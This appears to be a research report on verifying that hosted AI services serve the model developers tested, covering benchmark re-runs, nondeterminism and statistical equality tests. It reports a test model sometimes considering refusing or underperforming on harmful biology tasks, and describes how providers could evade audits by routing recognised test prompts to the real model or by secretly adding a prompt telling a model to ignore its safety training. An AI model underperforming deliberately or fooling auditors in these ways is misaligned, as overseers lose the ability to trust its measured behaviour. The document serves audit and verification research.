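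Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, measured how much hosted open models vary in other respects, using data from the last quarter of 2025 collected through AI Ping, a service that routes requests among providers. List prices mostly stayed close to the official ones, but speed, maximum text length and error handling varied widely. Some providers reported a failed request as a success with an empty answer, which a carelessly written benchmark script would mark as wrong. Of the 18 providers tested for interface support, about 12 offered a typical model in OpenAI's request format and fewer than 4 offered it in Anthropic's.

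Several of the researchers work for AI Ping, which benefits if customers believe that providers differ, and they disclose this. The researchers did not test whether any provider had the right weights, but their findings show that a model with the right weights can still fail at a task because of how a provider serves it.

### Why identical weights give different answers

Even if every part of the claim holds, the service will not always return the same text. Sampling is one reason, but some variation remains at temperature 0.

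Computers round numbers after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, the numbers that can be represented between 256 and 512 are two apart. Adding 1 to 256 therefore rounds back to 256, and so does adding another 1. Adding the two 1s first and then 256 gives 258.

A language model computes long sums for every token. To use the hardware efficiently, a server processes requests from several users together in a batch. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that kernels, the low-level routines that run on graphics processors (GPUs), split these sums differently depending on the size of the batch. A user's answer therefore depends slightly on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines Lab, quoted by Willison (2025), calls this varying load the primary reason that nearly all endpoints give inconsistent outputs.

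The initial differences are tiny. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measures how much the probability of the top token varies. For a small reasoning model working on competition mathematics with two GPUs, the standard deviation was about 0.33 percentage points in BF16 and 0.07 in FP16, a 16-bit format with finer rounding. But if two tokens are nearly tied, a small shift can change which one is chosen, and the model then continues from different text. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites an experiment with 12 hardware and batch configurations, in which reasoning models diverged on essentially every problem within about 100 tokens. Accuracy varied by up to 9%, or about three problems on the 30-problem test.

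An exact match is therefore the wrong test for text, because an honest provider would fail it. The same-distribution standard also needs some tolerance. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) treats these numerical effects as shifts in the token probabilities, so they matter at higher temperatures as well. The tolerance can be small, since an auditor would need about 180,000 requests to detect a shift in a token's probability from 50% to 50.33%, at 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate.

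Providers can remove the variation. Thinking Machines Lab published kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for serving models, built on them. These kernels make matrix multiplication about 20% slower and guarantee identical results only on one type of GPU, though newer methods extend the guarantee across types. A developer that controls its own service could use such software, and it would then make sense to compare outputs exactly.

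Outsiders cannot impose this. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), OpenAI lets customers fix the random seed and returns a "system fingerprint" meant to help them track changes. But the seed controls only the sampling, and the provider supplies the fingerprint, as it does the model name.

### Quantized copies and new system prompts

A quantized copy does not have the same weights as the original. Whether it breaks the developer's claim depends on what the developer released and tested. Moonshot's deployment guide for its open model Kimi K2, which Wu and colleagues cite, is for weights in FP8, an 8-bit format. FP8 is therefore the precision the developer intended, and a host that serves Kimi K2 at 4 bits without saying so departs from it. With a secret model, the relevant precision is the one at which the developer ran its published tests. A developer that tested at 16 bits and serves at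 8 should at least show that the scores hold at 8 bits.

A new system prompt doesn't change the weights, but it can change the model's answers far more than quantization does. Anthropic's system prompt on claude.ai improved how Mythos 5 handled self-harm. An auditor who looked only at the weights would miss that improvement, and would also miss a prompt that made the model worse. A safety result obtained with Anthropic's prompt applies to claude.ai, but not to a company that uses the same model with its own prompt.

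### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on June 9, 2026, has the same weights as Mythos 5. Classifiers checked each request and intercepted those that seemed to concern cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, as well as suspected attempts to copy the model's abilities. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered the intercepted requests instead, and users saw a notice. API customers, including most benchmarkers, got a refusal unless they had turned on this fallback.

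Benchmarkers had to decide whether Fable 5's score should include answers from its fallback model, Opus 4.8. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the testing company Vals AI published results both ways. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% with the fallback and came second. When Vals AI counted refusals as wrong answers, Fable 5 scored 55.56% with the same weights and came 94th. The gap implies that the classifiers stopped Fable 5 on at least 37% of the questions, since Opus 4.8 must have answered that many correctly.

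Artificial Analysis saw a fallback on about 8% of its tasks and published a blended score. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the model sometimes changed partway through, and the software recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. The pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests because Anthropic required users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, which would have exposed the private questions.

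Anthropic disclosed the fallback, but it still means that Fable 5 has no single score. A score that includes the fallback measures what customers get, while a score on unflagged questions measures the weights on only those questions. Removing the classifiers would allow a test of the weights on every question, but the public can't use that version.

The setup has also kept changing. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, flagged biology requests now go to Opus 5, while flagged cybersecurity requests still go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic updated its biology classifier on its own platforms on August 6, with Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's platforms to follow, so for a time the safeguards depended on where a customer bought access. A claim about Fable 5 therefore needs a date and a provider as well as a version.

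Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes what it calls sticky routing. Once a conversation has fallen back to another model, later requests in it that allow fallback go straight to that model for about an hour. An auditor who asks a flagged question and then ten harmless ones in the same conversation may be testing Opus on all of them. The response names the model that answered, but the auditor has to trust Anthropic's label.

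At launch, Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not see. If a request seemed to be about developing leading AI models, Fable 5 still answered, but Anthropic deliberately limited how useful the answer was. The original system card, as quoted by Willison (2026), listed three possible methods: changing the prompt, steering vectors and parameter-efficient fine-tuning. A steering vector is a list of numbers that the software adds to the model's internal activity while the model runs. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning usually trains a small set of additional weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With any of these methods, the original weights could pass an inspection even though Anthropic had made the model less capable.

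Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports the company's estimate that the invisible safeguard affected about 0.03% of traffic. An auditor who sent 1,000 typical requests would have had a 26% chance of including even one affected request. Researchers learned of the safeguard from Anthropic's 319-page system card. After they protested, the company apologized and switched to a visible fallback. According to a statement reposted by Willison (2026), Anthropic had kept the safeguard invisible because users can probe a visible one, so making it robust takes longer.

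### GPT-5.6 Sol and "representative" checkpoints

After the August update to GPT-5.6 Sol, that name referred to two checkpoints, the new one in ChatGPT and the July one in Codex and ChatGPT Work. In the notation of Wu and colleagues, they had the same *m* but different *ν*. An auditor who compared ChatGPT with answers recorded in July might well have correctly found a difference, although OpenAI had hidden nothing.

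OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) calls the updated models distinct from the earlier ones but gives them the same risk ratings, in effect applying the same-conclusion standard. Some of the evidence comes from measurements of both versions. For requests related to severe biological harm, 94.3% of the July version's answers and 95.4% of the August version's were not unsafe.

OpenAI skipped other tests. One would have measured how well the model predicts whether modified virus shells assemble. OpenAI reasoned soundly that the result could not have changed the model's biological rating. The rating follows the majority of three tests, and the other two had already come out below their thresholds for the highest rating. OpenAI skipped the self-improvement tests because the two versions had similar capabilities elsewhere. That reason is weaker, since a model can improve at one task without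 improving at others.

Late training that a developer describes as small or incremental raises the same difficulty. Like OpenAI in its August cybersecurity tests, Anthropic relied on a checkpoint it called "representative". Experts did most of the hands-on tests for biological weapons on this earlier snapshot of Mythos 5. Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote that it had not directly compared the snapshot with the final model, but expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar. It did run its automated tests for novel biological weapons on the final model, which was sensible because its verdict on those weapons was the least clear.

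When a developer calls its late training incremental, it is describing the amount of training, but the safety conclusion depends on how much the model's behavior changed. The developer could repeat a few of the tests on the final checkpoint and publish both results. The August version of Sol scored 44% on one test of laboratory troubleshooting, against OpenAI's threshold of 54%, so a shift of a point or two would not have mattered.

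### What a test of behavior can establish

With secret weights, an outside auditor usually has only the answers to go on. There is a general argument that these can show that two models differ but never that they are the same:

1. An auditor sends a finite number of prompts and receives a finite number of answers.
2. Some other model, or combination of models, could give the same answers to those prompts and behave differently on the rest.
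3. Even on the prompts in the test, a limited sample fits many slightly different distributions.
4. A passed test is therefore compatible with a different model.
5. A large enough difference on a single prompt, by contrast, is strong evidence that the two distributions differ.
6. Many changes can cause the same difference in the text, including quantization, a new system prompt, a software fault and another checkpoint.
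7. A failed test therefore does not show which part of the claim is false, or whether anyone intended it.

The strength of a passed test depends heavily on whether the provider could recognize the test questions. If a service matches the reference on thousands of unpredictable prompts, the simplest explanation is that it runs the same model. But if the prompts are recognizable, a dishonest provider can easily pass the test while serving users a different model. Wu and colleagues describe a router that sends any prompt it recognizes as a test to the real model and everything else to a substitute. If the test questions are public, the router only needs a list of them.

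A failed test is not conclusive either, because it can be a false alarm or the reference may be at fault. Wu and colleagues have to assume that their reference is authentic and that both sides use the same declared settings. With a secret model, the reference is often a set of recorded answers. If an auditor has lost track of the temperature used to produce them and samples at a different one, the test can fail even though the model is the same.

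An auditor can try to narrow down the cause of a difference by comparing the service with several candidates, such as a quantized copy and the same model with another prompt, to see which fits best. This is feasible for open models, but only the developer can produce the candidates for a secret model.

An auditor can also show that two models differ by less than a chosen margin, which is a weaker claim than sameness. In an equivalence test, the auditor starts by assuming that the models differ by at least that margin, and rejects the assumption only if the plausible range for the difference lies entirely inside the margin. Suppose the tested model answers heads 50% of the time, and the released model gives exactly 50 heads in 100 requests to flip a coin. The 95% range for the released model's true share of heads runs from about 40% to 60%, so the auditor cannot rule out a difference of five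 percentage points. A larger sample could rule it out, but only for the kind of prompt tested.

### Whether relevant behavior is enough

One reply is that safety claims can be checked without showing that the two models are the same. If a developer says that its model refuses to help with biological weapons, an auditor can send the public model such requests and count the refusals. On this view, a change to the weights matters only if it changes the refusals. Unlike comparing weights, this approach also takes account of the system prompt and filters, which affect what users receive.

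The reply is convincing for common behavior, but the most dangerous behavior may be rare. Suppose the released model gives a usable answer to one in 10,000 harmful requests, while the tested model never did. An auditor who sends 1,000 such requests has less than a 10% chance of seeing a bad answer, and would need to send about 30,000 to raise that chance to 95%. Yet a service with many millions of users could produce such answers regularly. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect deviations on kinds of prompts it does not use, or precisely estimate the probability of rare events.

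Filters make auditing harder still. An auditor who asks Fable 5 about dangerous biology gets a refusal or an answer from Opus, and learns almost nothing about what the underlying weights could do for someone who got past the classifiers. If the released weights were identical to the tested ones, results from deeper tests before release would apply to the public model. But those tests also only sample the model's behavior, and some were run on different weights. Anthropic's expert testers used a version of Mythos 5 trained without the usual refusals. That version should reveal at least as much dangerous ability as the released one, but Anthropic noticed that it, too, sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on a small share of harmful biology tasks.

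## Re-running benchmarks on the public model

The simplest audit is to run the published test again on the public endpoint and compare the two scores. Rare behavior is hard to sample, but a benchmark score summarizes a model's performance on every question in a test, and an outsider can measure it fairly cheaply. The auditor doesn't need the weights, so this works on models whose weights are secret as well as on open ones. The auditor does need the questions, the scoring method and a paid account, so it doesn't work if the developer keeps the questions private.

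### How large a gap has to be

Suppose that a benchmark has *n* = 200 questions and the tested model answered half of them correctly, so *p* = 0.5. The standard error of that score, which is the typical size of its chance error, is

SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.25/200) ≈ 3.5 percentage points.

The auditor's score for the public model also has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is √(3.5² + 3.5²) ≈ 5 points. To keep the false alarm rate at 5%, the auditor should raise an alarm only if the gap exceeds 1.96 × 5, or about 10 points. This test would catch a true drop of 10 points only half the time. To be caught 80% of the time, a drop would have to be about 14 points.

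An audit uses the same questions for both runs, but this calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different sets of questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, distinguishes data noise, which comes from the choice of test questions, from prediction noise, which comes from random variation in the model's answers. If both runs use the same model and questions, the data noise cancels and only the prediction noise is left.

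How much this helps depends on the questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through an example in which the model's chance of solving a question is spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average variance of a single answer, *σ*², is then 1/6, or two thirds of the total. If both sides ask every question *K* times and average the results, the standard error of the difference is

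SE = √(2*σ*²/(*nK*)).

For 200 questions asked once, this gives 4.1 points, so a gap has to exceed 8 points. With ten repeats on both sides, a gap of 2.5 points is enough. But if the developer ran its test only once, the gap has to exceed 5.7 points no matter how often the auditor repeats the test, because the auditor can't reduce the noise in the published score.

Wang gives similar figures for typical pairs of different models on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With one run of each model, the smallest significant gap between their overall scores is 11 points. Either comparing the scores question by question (pairing) or averaging over repeated runs reduces it to 8 points, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

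Question-by-question results can also reveal differences that cancel out in the total. Suppose the tested model solved question 17 in all ten runs and the public model failed it in all ten. If the two were the same model under the same settings, the chance of such a split on a given question would be at most about one in 500,000. If another question had the opposite result, the two differences would cancel out in the total score. The auditor needs the developer's results for each question to make this comparison, but a launch page normally gives only the total.

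Auditors can easily underestimate the noise in benchmark scores. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for comparing test results, warns that two runs of one model can produce scores further apart than the published scores of two rival models. Messing (2026), cited in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), found that typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. An auditor whose standard error was half its true size would raise a false alarm about a third of the time instead of the intended 5%. As a precaution, auditors can first test a model against itself to see how often their method finds a difference.

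Lowering the temperature to remove the noise changes what the auditor measures. In one of Miller's examples, a model scores 67% on a true-or-false test at a temperature of 1 and 75% at 0.

### Developers' scores and independent scores

Epoch AI compared developers' scores on GPQA-Diamond, the set of 198 science questions, with scores from its own tests. It took one model from each of eight developers, choosing the best performer among those it had tested. For each model it calculated

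*z* = (developer's score − Epoch AI's score) / Epoch AI's standard error.

A *z* above 1.96 or below −1.96 would be significant at the 5% level.

| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Standard error | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | 3.2 | 0.53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | 3.2 | −0.06 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | 2.8 | 1.00 |
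| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | 2.0 | 0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | 2.6 | 0.62 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 2.7 | 0.15 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | 2.7 | −1.00 |

Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch AI used one from an outside tester that Mistral endorsed.

None of the eight gaps is close to significant, and Epoch AI concludes that systematic overstatement is probably rare. That seems fair for this benchmark, but the test would have missed any gap smaller than about 4 to 6 points. Epoch AI could have used a stricter test. It runs most models 16 times on GPQA-Diamond, which leaves less than one point of prediction noise, so most of its standard error must be data noise. That noise largely cancels because the developers used the same questions. Epoch AI also cautions that it covered only one model per developer and that the test would not reveal a systematic bias in its own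 setup.

Llama 4 Maverick passes this check on GPQA-Diamond, and that score may well have come from the weights that Meta released. But its advertised LMArena score came from a different version, so an accurate score on one benchmark gives little assurance about the score on another.

*How We Built This* describes a larger comparison, with data up to March 2026, in which developers' scores were typically about 0.2 points higher than independent ones. Only 15 benchmarks had enough scores from both developers and independent evaluators. The project flags unusually large gaps separately to keep data-entry errors from distorting the results, but an auditor would most want to investigate those gaps.

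One large gap is missing from the table of eight. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA-Diamond for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. Epoch AI measured an average of 55% over 16 runs, with a standard error of 3 points, so *z* is about 3.3. Epoch AI attributed the gap to different test settings but could not identify which ones, because testers often do not publish their prompt and temperature.

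### Testing hosts against a reference

If the weights are public, an auditor can run its own copy and does not have to rely on the developer's score. Artificial Analysis (2026) began doing this in August 2026 with its Endpoint Accuracy Index. The firm runs the official weights on its own servers at the precision the developer recommends, and publishes the complete setup. It then gives three tests to this reference and to each commercial endpoint:

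- BFCL-500 consists of 500 tasks in which the model has to call software tools correctly, each repeated 3 times.
- HLE-250 consists of 250 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, each repeated 10 times.
- AA-LCR-25 consists of 25 questions about long documents, with around 100,000 tokens of input per question. Artificial Analysis repeated each one 10 times at first and now repeats it 25 times.

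The index is the average of the endpoint's three scores, each expressed as a percentage of the reference's score, so 100 means a match. An endpoint is at parity if the 95% confidence interval around its index includes 100. The interval allows for chance variation in both the reference's and the endpoint's runs.

In August, some endpoints serving OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b scored 22% on tool calling, compared with 37% for the reference. Some endpoints for another open model, GLM-5.2, cut answers off so early that they scored at most half as high as the reference on HLE-250.

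By November, Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) covered 103 endpoints, 24 of which scored below the reference. Only two or three would be expected to do so by chance. The causes the firm found were limits on output length, shorter reasoning, mishandled tool calls, and time limits or broken connections. None of these requires different weights, although a substitute model could also reason more briefly. One endpoint did worse on two of the tests even though the firm observed no cut-off answers or shortened reasoning. The average interval is about 4 points either way, so an endpoint that loses 3% of the model's accuracy will usually pass.

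Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, tests hosts because their mistakes make its models look bad. Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends an endpoint 4,000 requests, records whether the model tries to call a tool each time, and compares these decisions with those from Moonshot's own service. The measure of agreement is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the endpoint's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's tool calls that the endpoint also made. When Moonshot tested its own service repeatedly on Kimi K2 Thinking, F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, averaged only 76%, so the company set the pass mark at 73%. In November 2025 two hosts scored below that mark. One of them had called tools 3,657 times, compared with 1,958 times for Moonshot's service.

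The verifier also checks whether tool calls have the right format. Moonshot's own service made no formatting errors, but vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an engineer who ran the same published weights on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and at first got results the engineer called "broken". One difference was that Moonshot's service renames earlier tool calls before the model reads them, a step other hosts had to add themselves.

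Moonshot later released the broader Kimi Vendor Verifier alongside its model Kimi K2.6. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* explains that many complaints about low benchmark scores had turned out to involve wrong sampling settings, so the new suite first checks that the endpoint enforces the right ones. According to EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)*, the check deliberately sends wrong values, and the endpoint passes if it rejects them.

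Five tests follow. OCRBench checks image handling in five minutes, and MMMU Pro checks it on more varied pictures. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, requires long answers, which expose memory faults and quantization damage that short tests miss. The last two tests cover tool calls and programming. Moonshot needed about 15 hours to run the whole suite on two servers with eight GPUs each.

Both projects depend on a reference that an auditor of a secret model does not have. Artificial Analysis has its own copy of the weights. Moonshot treats its own service as correct, but an auditor cannot trust the developer's service when the developer is under suspicion. Developers of secret models could still report scores the way Moonshot does. For AIME 2025, it gives an average of 98.4% over 32 runs, along with the sampling settings, including temperature, and the output limit. With such details for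 Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI could have tested the model under matching conditions.

### Why a gap does not identify its cause

A significant gap may have nothing to do with the weights. Any of these could produce one:

- The scaffold may differ. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming skill, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15, according to Epoch AI.
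- The request format may differ. The developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on a tool-use test between its own request format and the standard one.
- The endpoint may limit the length of answers. One endpoint for GLM-5.3 stopped after 16,384 tokens and scored 7.6% on HLE-250, compared with 63.6% for Artificial Analysis's reference.
- The endpoint may ignore the requested reasoning effort. Moustafa (2026), in *So you want to use OpenRouter?*, sent one prompt at three effort levels to every host of a DeepSeek model and found several where the setting seemed to make no difference.
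- The scoring may be stricter. Epoch AI gives no credit for an answer in the wrong format, and one model scored 15% on its four-choice questions, where random guessing would earn 25%.

The auditor can rule out some of these causes by counting reasoning tokens and looking for answers that stop midway. Others depend on details that only the developer knows, which is why outsiders could not fully explain the drop in o3's FrontierMath score. Cai and colleagues point out that a provider that doesn't disclose its temperature can blame a low score on temperature. The auditor's best next step is to ask for the developer's exact settings and repeat the test with them. If the gap remains, a different checkpoint becomes a more likely explanation.

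### Why equal scores do not show equal models

Many different models can get the same benchmark score, because a score reduces thousands of tokens of output to one number. Cai and colleagues compared Llama 3 70B with a copy quantized to 8 bits. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the original scored 78.2% and the copy 77.8%. On GPQA-Diamond the copy scored higher, 33.2% against 29.6%, so an auditor looking for a drop would have found nothing wrong. Similarly, in the Endpoint Accuracy Index, all three endpoints that served GLM-5.3 Flash at 4 bits were at parity with the 8-bit reference.

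Some benchmarks are now so easy that they can't distinguish even unrelated models. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash at 95.3%, a difference of two questions out of 198. A provider could substitute one model for the other on every request and still pass this test.

Mixing models is also hard to detect. If a provider sends a tenth of its requests to a model that scores 20 points lower, the overall score drops by only 2 points. That is below the 2.5-point threshold in the earlier example with 200 questions and ten repeats on each side.

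All of this assumes that the provider treats the test like any other traffic. Public test sets are the easiest for a provider to recognize, because it can download the questions too. Cai and colleagues add that the provider could recognize reworded questions by comparing meanings, and could return stored answers without running the real model. They present this as a possible attack and do not report any cases of it. The attack would take little effort, since 16 runs of GPQA-Diamond take only 3,168 requests. Repeating the test to reduce noise also makes an audit easier to spot, because few ordinary customers send the same 198 questions 16 times.

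Keeping some questions private makes simple matching harder. Moonshot, for example, published only half of the requests in its first verifier. Private questions also guard against a model that has seen the public ones in training. Such a model could score well on the public questions from memory, even if it is not the one the developer tested.

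## Comparing a service's answers with a trusted copy

An equality test checks whether two sources of text produce answers from the same distribution. The auditor sends the same prompts to the service and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures how much the two sets of answers differ. This comparison takes the wording of the answers into account, while a benchmark score records only whether each answer was right.

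The researchers behind the three tests below mainly wanted to check companies that host open models, so they could take the reference for granted.

### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2025), in *Model Equality Testing*, start from the fact that a model rarely writes the same long answer twice. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so there are about 10^255 possible answers of 50 tokens. Two honest samples may not have a single answer in common, and counting exact matches would tell the auditor nothing. Gao and colleagues count partial matches instead. Their measure of similarity, the Hamming kernel, is the number of positions at which two answers have the same token:

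*k*(*a*, *b*) = Σ_i 1{*a_i* = *b_i*}.

The term in the sum is 1 if the tokens at position *i* match and 0 if they don't. The test compares the average similarity within each sample with the average similarity between the two samples. This gives the squared maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD²:

MMD² = E[*k*(*a*, *a*′)] + E[*k*(*b*, *b*′)] − 2E[*k*(*a*, *b*)].

Here *a* and *a*′ are separate answers the reference gives to one prompt, *b* and *b*′ are separate answers the endpoint gives to the same prompt, and E is the average. If the reference and the endpoint have the same distribution of answers, the three averages are equal and MMD² is zero.

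Suppose an auditor asks for a three-letter word and treats each letter as a token. The reference returns CAT, CAT and CAR, and the endpoint returns CUP, CUP and CAP. The two CATs match in three positions and each matches CAR in two, so the average within the reference sample is (3 + 2 + 2)/3 = 7/3. The average within the endpoint's sample is also 7/3. Between the samples, every reference word matches each CUP in one position and CAP in two, so the average is (1 + 1 + 2)/3 = 4/3. The estimate of MMD² is therefore 7/3 + 7/3 − 2 × 4/3 = 2.

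A permutation test shows whether an MMD² of 2 is unusually large. If the two models are the same, chance determines which words came from which source, so the auditor can shuffle the words into new groups and recalculate. There are ten ways to divide these six words into two groups of three. The actual division gives the highest value, and the next highest is about 0.9. The p-value is the share of divisions that score at least as high as the actual one. Here it is 1/10, so six words are too few to reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. An auditor who can draw as many reference answers as needed can instead compare many pairs of reference samples to see how large MMD² gets by chance.

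The Hamming kernel can miss differences between models because it depends only on how often each token appears at each position. Suppose each letter is a token, and one model answers IN or AT with equal probability while another answers IT or AN with equal probability. MMD² is then zero, even though the two models never give the same answer. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because kernels that can detect every difference may need far larger samples.

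To measure the test's power, the researchers altered five open models. They quantized the weights to 8 and 4 bits, converted them from 32 to 16 bits, and added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that lets a provider recognize its own text. The prompts were 25 short excerpts from Wikipedia in five languages, which the models continued for up to 50 tokens. With an average of ten answers per prompt from both the altered model and the original, the median power was 77.4%. The test was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, though few auditors would call that change a substitution.

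The fine-tuning experiment is more relevant to a developer that keeps training its model after testing it. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 1,000 examples at a low learning rate. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training data was computer code, which has little to do with continuing a Wikipedia article. A late fix to one behavior may therefore be detectable in answers to unrelated prompts.

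Commercial endpoints often return plain text without marking the tokens, so an auditor has to compare characters, which makes the test less powerful. With characters, the test still had 100% power when an unrelated model replaced Llama 3.1 8B. Its power was 76% when the substitute was the older Llama 3 8B, and 7% when it was a copy quantized to 8 bits, barely above the 5% false alarm rate. Gao and colleagues also found that models from the same family usually give more similar answers than models of the same size, so neighboring checkpoints are presumably among the hardest pairs to tell apart.

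In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints, run by nine companies, that served four Llama models. An endpoint could legitimately use 32-bit or 16-bit weights, so a single test rejected an endpoint only if its answers differed significantly from those of both versions. They repeated each test on ten samples and failed an endpoint if at least half of the repeats rejected it. Eleven of the 31 failed.

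Amazon Bedrock and Perplexity had the most failures, and Perplexity failed on every model and every type of prompt. On the Wikipedia prompts, its Llama 3 8B was about as far from the reference as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity may still have been serving Llama 3. Its answers varied less than the reference's, which would also happen if its endpoint ignored the requested temperature and used a lower one. All of Together AI's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, and the researchers did not share results with any provider before publication.

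### The rank-based uniformity test

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send ordinary user questions to the endpoint, each only once, to make the audit harder to spot. They make up for the small sample by drawing 100 answers to each question from their own copy of the model.

Zhu and colleagues' method first scores each answer. For every token in the answer, the reference model ranks its whole vocabulary from the most to the least probable next token, and the auditor records the rank of the token that actually came next. The score is the average natural logarithm of these ranks. For example, an answer whose four tokens ranked 1, 1, 4 and 2 scores (0 + 0 + 1.39 + 0.69)/4 = 0.52. Of the five scores they compared, including the log probability of the answer, this one separated models best.

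They then find where the endpoint's answer falls among the *m* = 100 reference answers to the same prompt:

*r* = (number of lower-scoring reference answers + *U* × number with the same score) / *m*.

*U* is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If 60 reference answers score lower and none ties, *r* is 0.6.

If the endpoint runs the reference model, its answer is a 101st draw from the distribution that produced the other 100. When the auditor sorts all 101 answers by score, the endpoint's answer is therefore equally likely to land in any position, and its rank *r* is uniform between 0 and 1, apart from a small rounding effect. This holds for every prompt, so the auditor can pool the ranks from many different prompts and check that they are uniform. There will be too many ranks near 1 if a substitute model often picks tokens that are unlikely under the reference model, and too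 many near 0 if the endpoint uses a lower temperature than the reference.

The check itself is the Cramér–von Mises test. The auditor sorts the *n* ranks from lowest to highest and compares each with the value it would have if all were evenly spaced:

*ω*² = 1/(12*n*) + Σ_i ((2*i* − 1)/(2*n*) − *r*_(*i*))².

Four evenly spaced ranks (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give the lowest possible value, about 0.02. Ranks of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 give 0.62. With many prompts, an endpoint serving the trusted model scores above 0.46 only about 5% of the time.

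Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts per audit from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They varied the share of requests that went to a substitute from none to all and calculated the average power over that range. A test that ignored the data and raised an alarm 5% of the time would score 0.05 on this measure. These are the results for quantized copies of three small models:

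| Model | Substitute | Rank-based test | MMD² test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4-bit copy | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral 7B | 4-bit copy | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 4-bit copy | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8-bit copy | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B | 8-bit copy | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 8-bit copy | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test did better than the MMD² test on all the 4-bit copies, and neither worked well on the 8-bit ones. Each test used 100 requests, which allowed only ten prompts for the MMD² test. Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts and 250 requests in their own experiments.

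Larger changes were easier to find. When a provider secretly added a system prompt telling the model to ignore its safety training, the rank-based test scored between 0.86 and 0.90. It also had more power than the MMD² test when one of five open models fully replaced another. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama and Mistral on 500 examples of either harmless instructions or harmful answers. The test detected the change within the first pass through the data, and more training made detection easier. These results are encouraging because the developer of a secret model is more likely to have trained its model further than to have swapped it for an unrelated one, but the experiments covered only small models.

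On live endpoints, the test rejected Llama 3.2 3B in 96% of trials at the hosting company Nebius and 99% at Novita. It rejected the same weights running on a different type of GPU in at most 9% of trials. The MMD² test rejected Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's hosting service every time, while the rank-based test rejected it 19% of the time. The difference came from a missing space at the start of each answer. The Hamming kernel compares answers position by position, so one missing character shifts everything after it out of alignment. Once Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the MMD² test's rejection rate fell to 21%.

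They acknowledge that they didn't test the method against a provider that knows how it works. Such a provider could send a prompt to the real model whenever it expects the substitute's answer to reveal the switch.

### Ventor-QTest

An auditor needs many expensive GPUs to run a private copy of a large open model, so Wu and colleagues designed Ventor-QTest to let the auditor use the developer's own service as the reference instead. That service has to report log probabilities and let the auditor supply the beginning of an answer for the model to continue. The endpoint under audit only has to return text.

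The first part of the test consists of very short, repeated requests. Each of 12 prompts asks the model to choose at random among two to four digits and reply with one token. Language models don't choose evenly even when told to, and the test checks whether the endpoint has the same preferences as the reference. The auditor asks the reference once per prompt and reads the probabilities directly, then sends the prompt to the endpoint 50 times and counts the replies. The measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

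*D* = Σ_i *q_i* ln(*q_i*/*p_i*),

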